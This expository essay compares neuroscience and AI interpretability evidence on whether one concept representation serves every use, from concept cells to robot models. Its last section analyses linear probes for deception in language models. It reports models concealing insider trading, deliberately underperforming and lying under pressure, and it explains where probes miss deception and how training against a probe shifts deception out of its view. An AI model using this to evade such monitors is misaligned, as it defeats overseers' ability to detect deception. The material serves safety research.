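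The hub isn't one uniform store. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, damage on the left is typically worse for verbal knowledge and damage on the right for social or non-verbal knowledge, and recent brain imaging suggests gradual differences within each lobe as well. Bozeat and colleagues later found that people with semantic dementia could use their own familiar objects better than unfamiliar examples of the same kind. A patient might be able to use the mug they have had for years but struggle with someone else's. Some of what lets the patient drink coffee must therefore be tied to that mug and that kitchen, and doesn't amount to a concept of mugs.

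### Cells that respond to one person

This evidence doesn't show what individual cells do. Researchers depend on people with severe epilepsy to study that, because surgeons implant electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures start. The electrodes can also record single neurons, mostly in the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus.

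In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed eight patients pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, then tested them with different pictures of those that had produced a response. They recorded from 993 units, where a unit is either one neuron or a few that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. Eight units responded to both a person or thing and its written name.

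One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people as Catwoman. Another responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House, so the unit's response matched what the patient took each building to be.

Roy counts similar cells as strong evidence for local representation. One of his examples responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, but also, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Responses to more than one person are common. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the well-known Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Another cell, described in the review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga, responded to Mr. T and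 Dolph Lundgren, who played Rocky's opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

Some researchers think these cells detect visual similarities between faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the evidence comes from studies that showed each picture only once and counted weak responses, and that the cells respond too late for ordinary visual processing. A written name also doesn't look like a face, so visual similarity can't fully explain the cells that respond to both.

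The 2005 figures allow a rough estimate of how many cells respond to each concept. About 13.3% of units responded to at least one picture, and those units responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures, so a typical picture activated 0.133 × 0.028, or about 0.37% of all units. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues calculated this more carefully in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* and got about half a percent. If the medial temporal lobe has a billion neurons, about five million respond to each concept. If a person can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

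These numbers are probably too high, because electrodes miss neurons that rarely fire, and the researchers chose pictures that had already produced responses. But the estimate would have to be millions of times too high for one cell per concept to be plausible. If only one cell in a billion stood for Aniston, researchers recording 47 units and showing 94 pictures would find a match in about four sessions out of a million. Partly for this reason, Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that each cell they recorded stood for only one thing. The recordings fit the idea that each concept activates a small fraction of cells, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

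Of the 51 units that responded to different pictures of the same thing, 38 responded to individual people, six to landmarks, five to kinds of animal and two to particular foods. The researchers had deliberately looked for things that the patients knew well, and people know a lot about their relatives and favourite actors. "Concept cells" therefore mostly respond to individuals, and it is less clear whether many respond to ordinary household objects such as cups.

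### The same person in another story

A cell that responds to several pictures of Halle Berry may not respond in every task that involves thinking of her. In rats and monkeys, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether the same is true of people.

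Researchers taught nine patients short stories. Two stories featured one person, such as Jackie Chan, at different times and places, and two featured someone else. The patients then retold the stories from memory. Of 737 units, 33 responded to one of the identities during learning, and only one of these responded differently depending on the story. During recall, none of the 22 units the researchers could analyse did. Using the activity of all the units together, a computer could identify the person in a story 84% of the time but could distinguish that person's two stories only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for either.

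Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses were close enough to count as equivalent, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence if the test was likely to miss one. The responses were equivalent in at least 95% of cases. The cells were also fairly stable across tasks. Of the 33, 94% responded when patients looked at the pictures, and of those the researchers could follow into recall, 73% still responded.

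Still, the patients could tell the stories apart, so their brains must have represented the difference somewhere. Rey and colleagues suggest that remembering Jackie Chan at a waterfall activates the cells for both together, and that neither group needs to change. This is plausible, but it conflicts with many brain-imaging studies and with some recordings from single human neurons. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* reports cells that responded differently to particular words when patients encountered them a second time in the experiment. It proposes that concept cells carry factual knowledge, while other, rarer cells carry memories of particular events. If so, the stability that Rey and colleagues found is a property of concept cells and not of the hippocampus as a whole.

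### The same biscuit under another question

A different story changes the surroundings in which a concept appears. Changing how the concept is used is closer to the question about cups, and Florian Mormann's group in Bonn has tested this more directly. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. On each trial, a patient read one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", "More expensive?" or "Like better?", then saw two pictures in a row and chose the one that better fitted the question. Patients could therefore judge the same biscuit by its size, its price or how much they liked it, depending on the question.

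One neuron responded to a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was. Another responded to any picture, but only after the question "Older?". A third responded to a picture of a train only when the patient had to judge which picture was brighter. Of the 597 neurons that distinguished between pictures, 524 showed no overall effect of the question. The question affected the activity of 200 neurons, including the other 73. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question.

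Comparing 597 with 50 exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose each session's four pictures for producing clear responses when patients just looked at them. This favours cells that respond without a question. But the researchers also trained a computer to recognise which picture a patient was seeing, using trials with some questions, and tested it on trials with others. It was right 99.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. It also recognised the question 76% of the time with pictures it hadn't been trained on, against 20% by chance.

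These results resemble a fixed pattern for the thing and a separate signal for the operator, and they also show how the two might be combined. In pairs of neurons from two connected regions, the picture neuron tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before the question neuron. This link appeared during the experiment and remained afterwards. However, the evidence comes from 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and the link was significant by itself in only two of those patients.

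A cell that stands for the same item across tasks can still fire at different times in each. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, the same group followed 61 concept neurons through a similar task. When a patient had to compare two pictures, 33 of these neurons became active again while the patient viewed a picture they didn't normally respond to, as if the patient had called the other item to mind. This didn't happen when the patient only had to count red crosses between the pictures. The task affected when an item's cell was active but, as far as anyone can tell, not which item the cell stood for.

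### Words change more than pictures do

Recordings made while people listen to speech show more dependence on context. Jamali and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded neurons in the left prefrontal cortex and sorted the words their patients heard into nine domains of meaning, such as actions, states and objects. Some neurons responded mainly to one domain. Their responses depended on what a word meant in its sentence, not how it sounded, so "sun" and "son" could produce different responses. But "sun" and "son" are different concepts, so this difference shows that context affects which concept a word brings to mind, not whether the representation of a single concept varies.

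*Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* compared activity in a frontal language area with two kinds of vector for each word, one that was the same in every sentence and one that a language model had adjusted to the surrounding words. The adjusted vectors matched the activity better, but the study had only three participants. The area also represents more than a sentence's individual concepts, so part of the better match may come from grammar or the topic of conversation.

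Context affects responses even in the hippocampus. In *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026) recorded 356 neurons while ten patients listened to 47 minutes of stories. The response to a word depended on the word itself and on a weighted sum of the words before it. These weights correlated only weakly with those the researchers inferred for the language model GPT-2, averaging 0.23 at best. When they tested each word separately, the match was significant for 16% of the words. The effect of the earlier words was no longer significant in a check on a fifth of the test data, which the researchers attributed to the smaller sample.

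This doesn't flatly contradict Rey and colleagues. A weighted sum still contains the word's own contribution, and a neuron's response could shift a little with each sentence while remaining clearly a response to the same thing. Context is also more likely to matter for a word like "run" or "light" than for a photograph of Jackie Chan.

### Which version of assembly survives

The strong version, in which nothing takes part in every use, has done badly in every test of recognising, naming, comparing or remembering. A patient with semantic dementia fails on the same items across different tests, and most of the recorded cells that respond to pictures keep their preferences when the question changes. The strong version could still be true if the hub had separate parts for each use and the disease happened to destroy all of an item's parts together, but nobody has offered a reason why it would.

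The strong version is most plausible for gripping and catching. Recordings from the medial temporal lobe provide no evidence about either, and D.F. could match her grip to a block without recognising its shape. But a grip that fits anything 8 cm wide isn't specific to cups, so its independence from the concept of a cup is only weak evidence against a single representation of that concept. When the right grip depends on what an object is for, patients who don't know what the object is start making mistakes. Catching a cup may need even less of the concept than gripping one does, in which case it hardly counts as a use of the concept.

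So only the weak version still fits the evidence, in which a concept has a common core and much else in its representation varies. It is harder to say how much the core contains. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think of concept cells as pointers to details stored elsewhere in the cortex, in which case the core would contain very little. Concept cells are found in the medial temporal lobe, but a patient known as H.M. kept his general knowledge and could still use the concepts he already had after surgeons removed much of that region on both sides. Concept cells are therefore probably more important for linking concepts to events than for storing what a cup is.

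That leaves the anterior temporal hub, where the gradual loss of detail in semantic dementia suggests something richer than a pointer. Piantadosi and colleagues would also expect a rich core, since they propose a single stored vector. To distinguish their account from the weak version of assembly, one would want to record from neurons in the hub while a person named a cup, judged its price and reached for its handle, but single-neuron recordings from this region are scarce.

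## Whether one representation serves every use: evidence from AI models

Neuroscientists can rarely record the brain cells they most want to study, but AI researchers can read and change every unit of an artificial network. AI researchers could in principle compare how one network names, defines, grips and catches a cup, though they have mostly studied language models, which produce text, and robot models, which produce movements.

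### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million features, which are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning, like the directions in a sparse autoencoder. They then mapped which features activated which others, and tested the map by changing features in the original model. According to the map, the model works as follows:

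1. The word "small", "petit" or "小" activates features for smallness.
2. The rest of the sentence activates features for opposites, which affect where the model's attention goes.
3. As a result, features for saying "large" become active.
4. Other features track the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark, and they determine which word for "large" the model writes.

Lindsey and colleagues swapped each of the three ingredients separately:

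| Ingredient | Replacement | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: opposites | Synonym features from an English sentence | A synonym of "small" in the original language |
| Concept: smallness | Heat features from an English sentence about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the original language |
| Language | Features for a different language | A word for "large" in the new language |

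The features for heat came from an English sentence but also worked in French and Chinese, so the mechanism that finds opposites must accept the same input in all three languages. The features for smallness could also be used to find either an opposite or a synonym, since swapping only the operation changed the answer from one to the other. Their activity stayed the same during the swap, but this isn't evidence of anything, because a change later in the network can't affect them.

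The overlap between languages was large but incomplete. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues classed as multilingual in this task, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten had enough influence to appear in all three maps. The features for saying "large" also tended to be more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which made English the default.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal to get synonyms. Their method doesn't explain how the features for opposites redirect attention, and it gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the sentences they try.

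Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs with their translations and found that the middle layers used many of the same features in different languages, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise reports a shared representation in language models, with language-specific processing in later layers.

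### Reading a word, planning a word and seeing a picture

Changing the language changes the use only slightly, since the model still reads one word and writes another. Reading a word and planning to write it are more different uses. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words are often active at the end of the first line, before the model has written any of the second. One of these is a feature for "green", which is also active when the model reads "green" in ordinary text, even if the word is misspelled.

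Lindsey and colleagues activated the feature for "green" or the one for "rabbit" at the end of the first line in 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the second line with the chosen word, often changing the rest of the line to fit. The same feature therefore serves both reading and planning. In the one poem where they varied the position of the change, it affected the final word only when made at the line break. Testing only other positions would have wrongly suggested that the feature plays no part in planning.

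Some features also respond to both words and pictures, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Like the human brain cell that responds to Halle Berry, this is good evidence that recognition uses a common representation for both, though the bridge is an individual thing and "cup" is a category.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that sparse autoencoders produce units with clearer single meanings when applied to the visual representations of models such as CLIP, which connects images with text. This is not enough to show that a model uses one representation for both pictures and words, because a unit that responds only to pictures of cups could still be separate from the one for the word "cup".

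### Operators inside a language model

Lindsey and colleagues describe the features for opposites as function vectors, which represent a task, such as naming an opposite, rather than a particular thing. The input directions of the synonym and antonym features all have positive dot products with one another, even though finding a synonym and finding an antonym are contrary tasks. Reversing the antonym direction would therefore not give a synonym direction.

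The same division between a concept and an operation appears when the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a sentence about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states also worked but had to be activated more strongly, so the operation seems to work better on some kinds of input than others.

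Models also reuse operations in very different contexts. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It helps with 36 + 59, but it is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal whose volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, in this case 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

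Operators can also take the form of linear maps. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a scheme in which a relation holds between two vectors x and y if

y ≈ Ax + b

The matrix A and the vector b depend only on the relation. Suppose cup is (2, 1), bowl is (1, 3), and the relation is "usually holds". If A swaps the two numbers and b is (1, 0), the map turns cup into (1, 2) + (1, 0) = (2, 2), which could be the vector for coffee, and bowl into (3, 1) + (1, 0) = (4, 1), which could be soup. Another relation, such as "is made of", would apply a different A and b to the same cup vector. Wattenberg and Viégas report that Hernandez and colleagues found something like this in language models in 2023.

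This is close to what Piantadosi and colleagues propose for people. But finding the opposite of "small" and recalling what a cup holds are both uses of language, and neither requires a model to do anything with an actual cup.

### One concept with two directions

Wattenberg and Viégas show how a model could have two directions for a single concept. So if a researcher found one direction for "cup" when a model describes cups and a different one when it plans a grip, that would not be enough to show that the model assembles the concept separately for each use.

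A layer with four units might represent cup as (1, 0, 0, 0) and bell as (0, 1, 0, 0). At each word, the layer adds the previous word's pattern, shifted two places to the right. In the text "cup bell", the pattern at "bell" is then (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0). The first unit represents "cup" at the current word, and the third represents "cup" one word earlier. An autoencoder trained on such patterns would probably learn a separate feature for each, although both represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

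Echo features can also mislead people who want to change what a model does. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for toxic language only on the last word of each text, which is usually harmless. The probe may pick up the direction for "the previous word was toxic". This direction could predict toxic language very well, but removing it might do little to make the next word less toxic, because the direction for "this word is toxic" remains. Several studies have found that the best vector for predicting behaviour isn't the best one for changing it, though echo features are only one possible explanation.

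One can test whether a model's directions for describing a cup and gripping it represent the same concept by checking whether the matrix that maps one to the other also works for other objects, such as bells and bottles. If it does, the model has a systematic way of moving concepts from one use to the other. Calling the two directions the same concept explains nothing if every object needs its own matrix.

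### Vectors that work like cloakroom tickets

Some vectors may have no meaning in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. Wattenberg and Viégas distinguish encoding by value, which stores the information itself, such as "blue", in the vector, from encoding by reference. A vector that encodes by reference stores something that can be used to find the information, as a cloakroom ticket can be used to find a coat without describing it.

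Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found signs of such references in language models. In the sentence "The cup is blue and the bowl is green," part of the pattern at "cup" might be (0.3, −0.8), with nearly the same numbers at "blue", while "bowl" and "green" share (−0.9, 0.2). The model finds the cup's colour by matching the numbers at "cup" with those at a colour word. The numbers for the cup could be completely different in another sentence, because they only need to match within each pair and differ between pairs.

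Such numbers would be hard to find with the usual tools. A probe needs a pattern that recurs whenever the concept does, and an autoencoder needs directions that recur across many texts. If the numbers are effectively random from one text to the next, both tools may fail to find a useful signal. Wattenberg and Viégas stress that much of their analysis is conjectural and uses idealised networks.

These tickets resemble the symbol Lormand suggested, whose only function might be to mark different patterns as being about the same thing. But Lormand's symbol would have to last, whereas a cup's ticket can differ from one sentence to the next. This makes it more like one of Loosemore's temporary atoms. A ticket can connect "blue" to the right cup, but the model would still need a lasting representation of the category to store information about cups in general.

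### Defining a concept and using it

Models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misuse it, which might suggest that they have different representations for the two tasks. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "haiku" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

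| Task | Published rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% | 24–33% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |

The published rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that guessing would score 1. A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three rates to undo this scaling. That seems to be a mistake, because the researchers say they scaled only the classification rate in this comparison.

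They call these failures "potemkins", after the fake villages, and argue that people who can define a concept clearly don't fail this way. According to the forum post, students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study should have tested people on the same tasks. The lack of a human comparison is a serious gap in the claim about people. It matters less to the finding that a model's definitions often didn't predict its use of a concept.

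The failures don't show that the models had separate representations. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A model could have a single, accurate representation of the rhyme scheme but be poor at using it to choose words, just as many people can recognise a sonnet but can't write one.

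Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the result was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in about 1.5%. The researchers interpret these contradictions as evidence of conflicting representations of one idea. But a model that is bad at producing examples but good at judging them will also contradict itself, even if it uses the same representation for both.

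The study also examined how a model used a concept only if the model had defined it correctly, so it couldn't have found models that misdefine a concept but use it well. This means it couldn't have found a double dissociation like those in patients with brain damage. Defining a concept may also be easier than using it, since textbooks contain many definitions to imitate. Success would be equally ambiguous, because a model could pass every task using four separate representations.

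These models are now old, and their error rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But newer models have shown a similar gap with unfamiliar rules. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems with altered physics. In a typical failure, a model correctly stated how a quantity decays, then calculated with a formula from ordinary physics. For example, if a rule made a ball lose 10% of its speed each second, a model might apply the 10% to the ball's energy instead. Energy depends on the square of speed, so the speed would fall by only about 5%.

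Lindsey and colleagues give better evidence of a difference between describing and doing, because they looked inside the model. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the total along one path, works out the last digit along another, and combines the results. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. So the model has one process for adding and another for explaining addition. This shows that the model can't report its own method, but both processes could still use the same representations of 36 and 59.

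### Does the word "cup" guide a robot's hand?

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build them by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it on recordings of robots at work. Some designs, such as π0.5, add a separate network called an action expert, which generates the movements. If the original model's concepts are still present after this training, they might influence how the robot moves its hand.

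Some units for words survive training for robot control. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, checked which words each neuron made more likely. They estimate that this training had converted fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions, while many others still stood for recognisable concepts. In a simulator, they raised the activity of 10 or 20 neurons associated with either "fast" or "slow". The robot's hand moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The model hadn't been taught which movements count as fast, so this is good evidence that some units for words also affect movement. But the result may not extend to "cup", because "cup" doesn't describe a movement directly as "fast" does.

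Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that most features in the robot model π0.5 corresponded to memorised stretches of particular training recordings. A minority were general, such as features for grasping anything or for a certain kind of object coming into view. Training on larger and more varied data produced more general features. A robot model may therefore have something like a concept of a cup alongside many features tied to recordings of one particular cup being moved.

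Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used probes to read properties such as the type of grip or the identity of the object in the robot's hand. If a probe with weights w gives the reading r for a pattern, the smallest change that moves the reading to a target t is

u = (t − r) × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With w = (3, 4) and the pattern (1, 0.5), the reading is 5. To raise it to 10, one adds 5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8). The new pattern is (1.6, 1.3), and its reading is 4.8 + 5.2 = 10.

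*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that Buurmeijer and colleagues could change π0.5's grip and its choice of object, and that Swann and colleagues could change which object the model chose when it had no instruction. So representations of objects affect action, at least in choosing what to reach for.

Grant and colleagues found that the movements could be tied to places instead of objects. They recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into the model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. If the activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the arm should have reached for the cup wherever it was in the new scene. In π0.5, the arm instead repeated the path from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In two models with other designs, it did so in only 52% and 57% of episodes.

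They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm and moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and closed on empty air if nothing was.

This result doesn't show that π0.5 lacks concepts of objects. Grant and colleagues copied activations at every moment into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. By then the network has presumably computed most of the movement, so the procedure nearly replays the earlier movement. Any robot that reaches for a cup must at some stage turn "the cup" into a position. Without the copied activations, the same arm went to the object's new position.

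The parts of the model that process images and text seem to determine the goal. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and then restored the right goal by changing activations where the instruction would have been. This worked in four of the five language-capable designs they tested. The result resembles Goodale and Milner's division between vision for recognising objects and vision for guiding the hand. But engineers built many of these models with a separate action expert, so part of the division comes from the design.

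Information that a probe can read from a robot model also may not affect what the robot does. A probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 trials. One of the other models succeeded in 96% of episodes with no instruction when the scene made the goal obvious. Instructions mattered much more when several goals were possible. Even if a probe finds "cup" in a robot model, the robot may still be acting only on visual input.

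These studies suggest that concepts of objects influence which thing a robot reaches for, and that later stages represent the movement in terms of positions. It is still unknown whether the concept also affects how the robot grips, because none of the studies changed the units for the word "cup" and checked whether the robot shaped its hand differently.

### The four-use test

A more direct test would find a direction for cups in one use and then change it in the other three. It needs a model that can produce both text and movement, and that is good enough at all four uses for the results to mean something. Robot simulators would do for gripping and catching. The objects should be vessels halfway between a cup and a bowl, like those in Labov's drawings, because an obvious cup might leave the concept with nothing to do. The test would work as follows:

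1. Record the model's activations while it describes many cups and bowls, and find the direction that best separates them.
2. Show the model new ambiguous vessels, and check that a push along this direction makes it describe them as cups or as bowls.
3. Apply the same push, without refitting the direction, while the model defines the kind of thing it sees, picks the vessel up and catches it.
4. Repeat the experiment with directions found in the other three uses.
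5. Compare the results with pushes of the same size in random directions, and with directions found by the same method in an untrained network.

If the concept has a common core, pushing the model's representation towards "bowl" should affect each use in a specific way. The model's definition should describe a bowl instead of a cup, and it should be more likely to grip the vessel by the rim than by the handle. In catching, its estimate of the object's size should increase. Under Aguado and López-Moliner's formula, an assumed width twice the real one would double the estimated time in the air, so the model's hand would arrive much too late.

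If altering a representation only makes the model perform worse in general, that isn't evidence that the model uses the representation for a given task, since damage to almost any part of a network can do the same. An effect that appears only at many times the representation's normal strength isn't good evidence either, because the change might put the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

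If the push changes descriptions and definitions but not movement, the researcher may have changed the wrong layer or acted too late, as with the poem, where a change worked only at the line break. The model may also have spare copies of the feature. In the robot models that Grant and colleagues studied, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. To check, the researcher could copy the whole pattern from a trial with an obvious bowl into the same layers at the same moment. If that doesn't change the grip either, the failure of the cup direction there is little evidence that movement uses a different representation.

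If copying the whole pattern works, the researcher would next test whether the cup's gripping direction is a transformed version of its describing direction. They would find the matrix that best maps describing directions to gripping directions for other objects, such as bottles, jugs and pans. They would then apply it to the cup's describing direction and test the effect of the result on the grip. Success would support the theory of Piantadosi and colleagues that a single representation takes a different form in each task.

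If the translated direction also fails, the researcher could look for a direction that separates cups from bowls only during gripping. The cups and bowls would need to be the same size and shape, because a direction for width or for having a handle isn't specific to cups. A direction that changes the grip but not the description would be evidence that this model has separate representations for the two uses. If there is no such direction, the model may grip the vessel using only its shape and position, without using the concept of a cup.

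## What follows for reading the concepts of a general AI system

The four-use test is about cups, but people who work on AI safety care more about concepts such as deception. They may want to find such a concept inside a system, monitor it while the system runs, or change it. A general AI system would use the concept in many ways, so all three tasks depend on how much those uses have in common.

| If the concept is | Finding it | Watching for it | Changing it |
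|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | Checking units one by one works | The same unit gives the signal in every use | Changing the unit affects every use |
| One pattern over many units | No single unit is enough, but a probe can learn the pattern | A probe works in every use, though similar concepts may set it off | A change affects every use, and similar concepts too |
| One direction | Examples from any use reveal it | One dot product works in every use | A push along it affects every use and ideally little else |
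| An assembly made for each use | Each use needs its own search, though comparing uses may reveal a core | A probe trained in one use may miss the others | A change in one use may not affect the others |

If a probe trained on one use of a concept works on all the others, that counts against the strong version of assembly. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the system may assemble the concept differently in each use, or the probe may have learned something that merely accompanied the concept in its training examples.

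### Finding a concept and not just its wording

Researchers usually look for a concept by comparing examples that have it with examples that lack it, but the two sets nearly always differ in other ways. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found this problem in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by language models. In one part of it, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this part are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking inside the model, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

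To isolate lying more closely, Al Zami and colleagues used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial as the reply to every question, then subtracted the model's average pattern for the unanswerable questions from its average pattern for the answerable ones. Since the replies were identical, the result should be a direction for knowing the answer. They tested it on lies and honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer". It separated the lies from the honest replies clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth.

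Even this direction may partly reflect differences between the two sets of questions, because a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. A second version with more closely matched questions reduced that to 86% and still passed all the tests the researchers had fixed in advance.

Wording doesn't explain every probe's success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined older probes that classify statements as true or false. Probes trained on statements about cities had reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about Spanish translations. A classifier given only the words, with no access to the model, reached 0.50.

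A concept may also have more than one direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statements at once. They then removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had five directions at right angles to one another. All five separated truth from falsehood well across the different kinds of statements. As Olah pointed out, a model does not necessarily use a direction that a probe can read.

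### What a missed use costs

Suppose a probe for deception catches 95 of 100 deceptive answers in one use, such as answering factual questions, because its training examples came from there. In another use, such as hiding something while carrying out a task, it catches only 30 of 100. If a share s of all deception happens in the unfamiliar use, the overall miss rate is

0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.70 × s

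| Share of deception in the unfamiliar use | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 63.5% |

A developer who tested the probe only on factual questions would expect it to miss 5%. The share can also change over time. If the developer trains the system to avoid whatever the probe catches, most of the remaining deception may be of the kind the probe misses.

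Adding a probe for the unfamiliar use would catch more deceptive answers but also raise more false alarms. Suppose the new probe also catches 95 of 100 deceptive answers in that use, and each probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 1,000 deceptive ones and 999,000 honest ones. The two probes together would catch at least 950 of the deceptive answers but could raise nearly 20,000 false alarms. With a separate probe for each of 50 uses, there could be hundreds of thousands of false alarms. So it matters a great deal whether a single probe can cover many uses.

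### Probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that one probe covered several uses. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Goldowsky-Dill's team instructed a model to be either honest or deceptive, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They excluded the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe couldn't simply check whether the finished statement was true. The probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. This was impressive because neither case closely resembles the factual statements used in training.

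Natarajan and colleagues then tried the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, where it averaged 0.689 across ten datasets. On a dataset where models lie about known facts under pressure, the probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Some of the drop may come from the change of model, since the probe also scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance.

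The activations did contain the information. When the researchers trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. They also wrote 57 other pairs of instructions, many for particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The best single pair raised the average from 0.689 to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because they chose the pairs after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use a matching probe for each.

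The kinds of deception seem to have something in common inside the model, which weakens the case for this advice. Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but failed on lies in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, including these lies. The failure of the narrower probes therefore doesn't show that a common direction was missing, because they had found other directions that worked equally well on their own training examples.

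The probes also failed when the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie in that setting because it goes against what the user expects. A probe for truth would be expected to classify that statement differently, so this failure is probably better evidence about the definition of lying than about the model.

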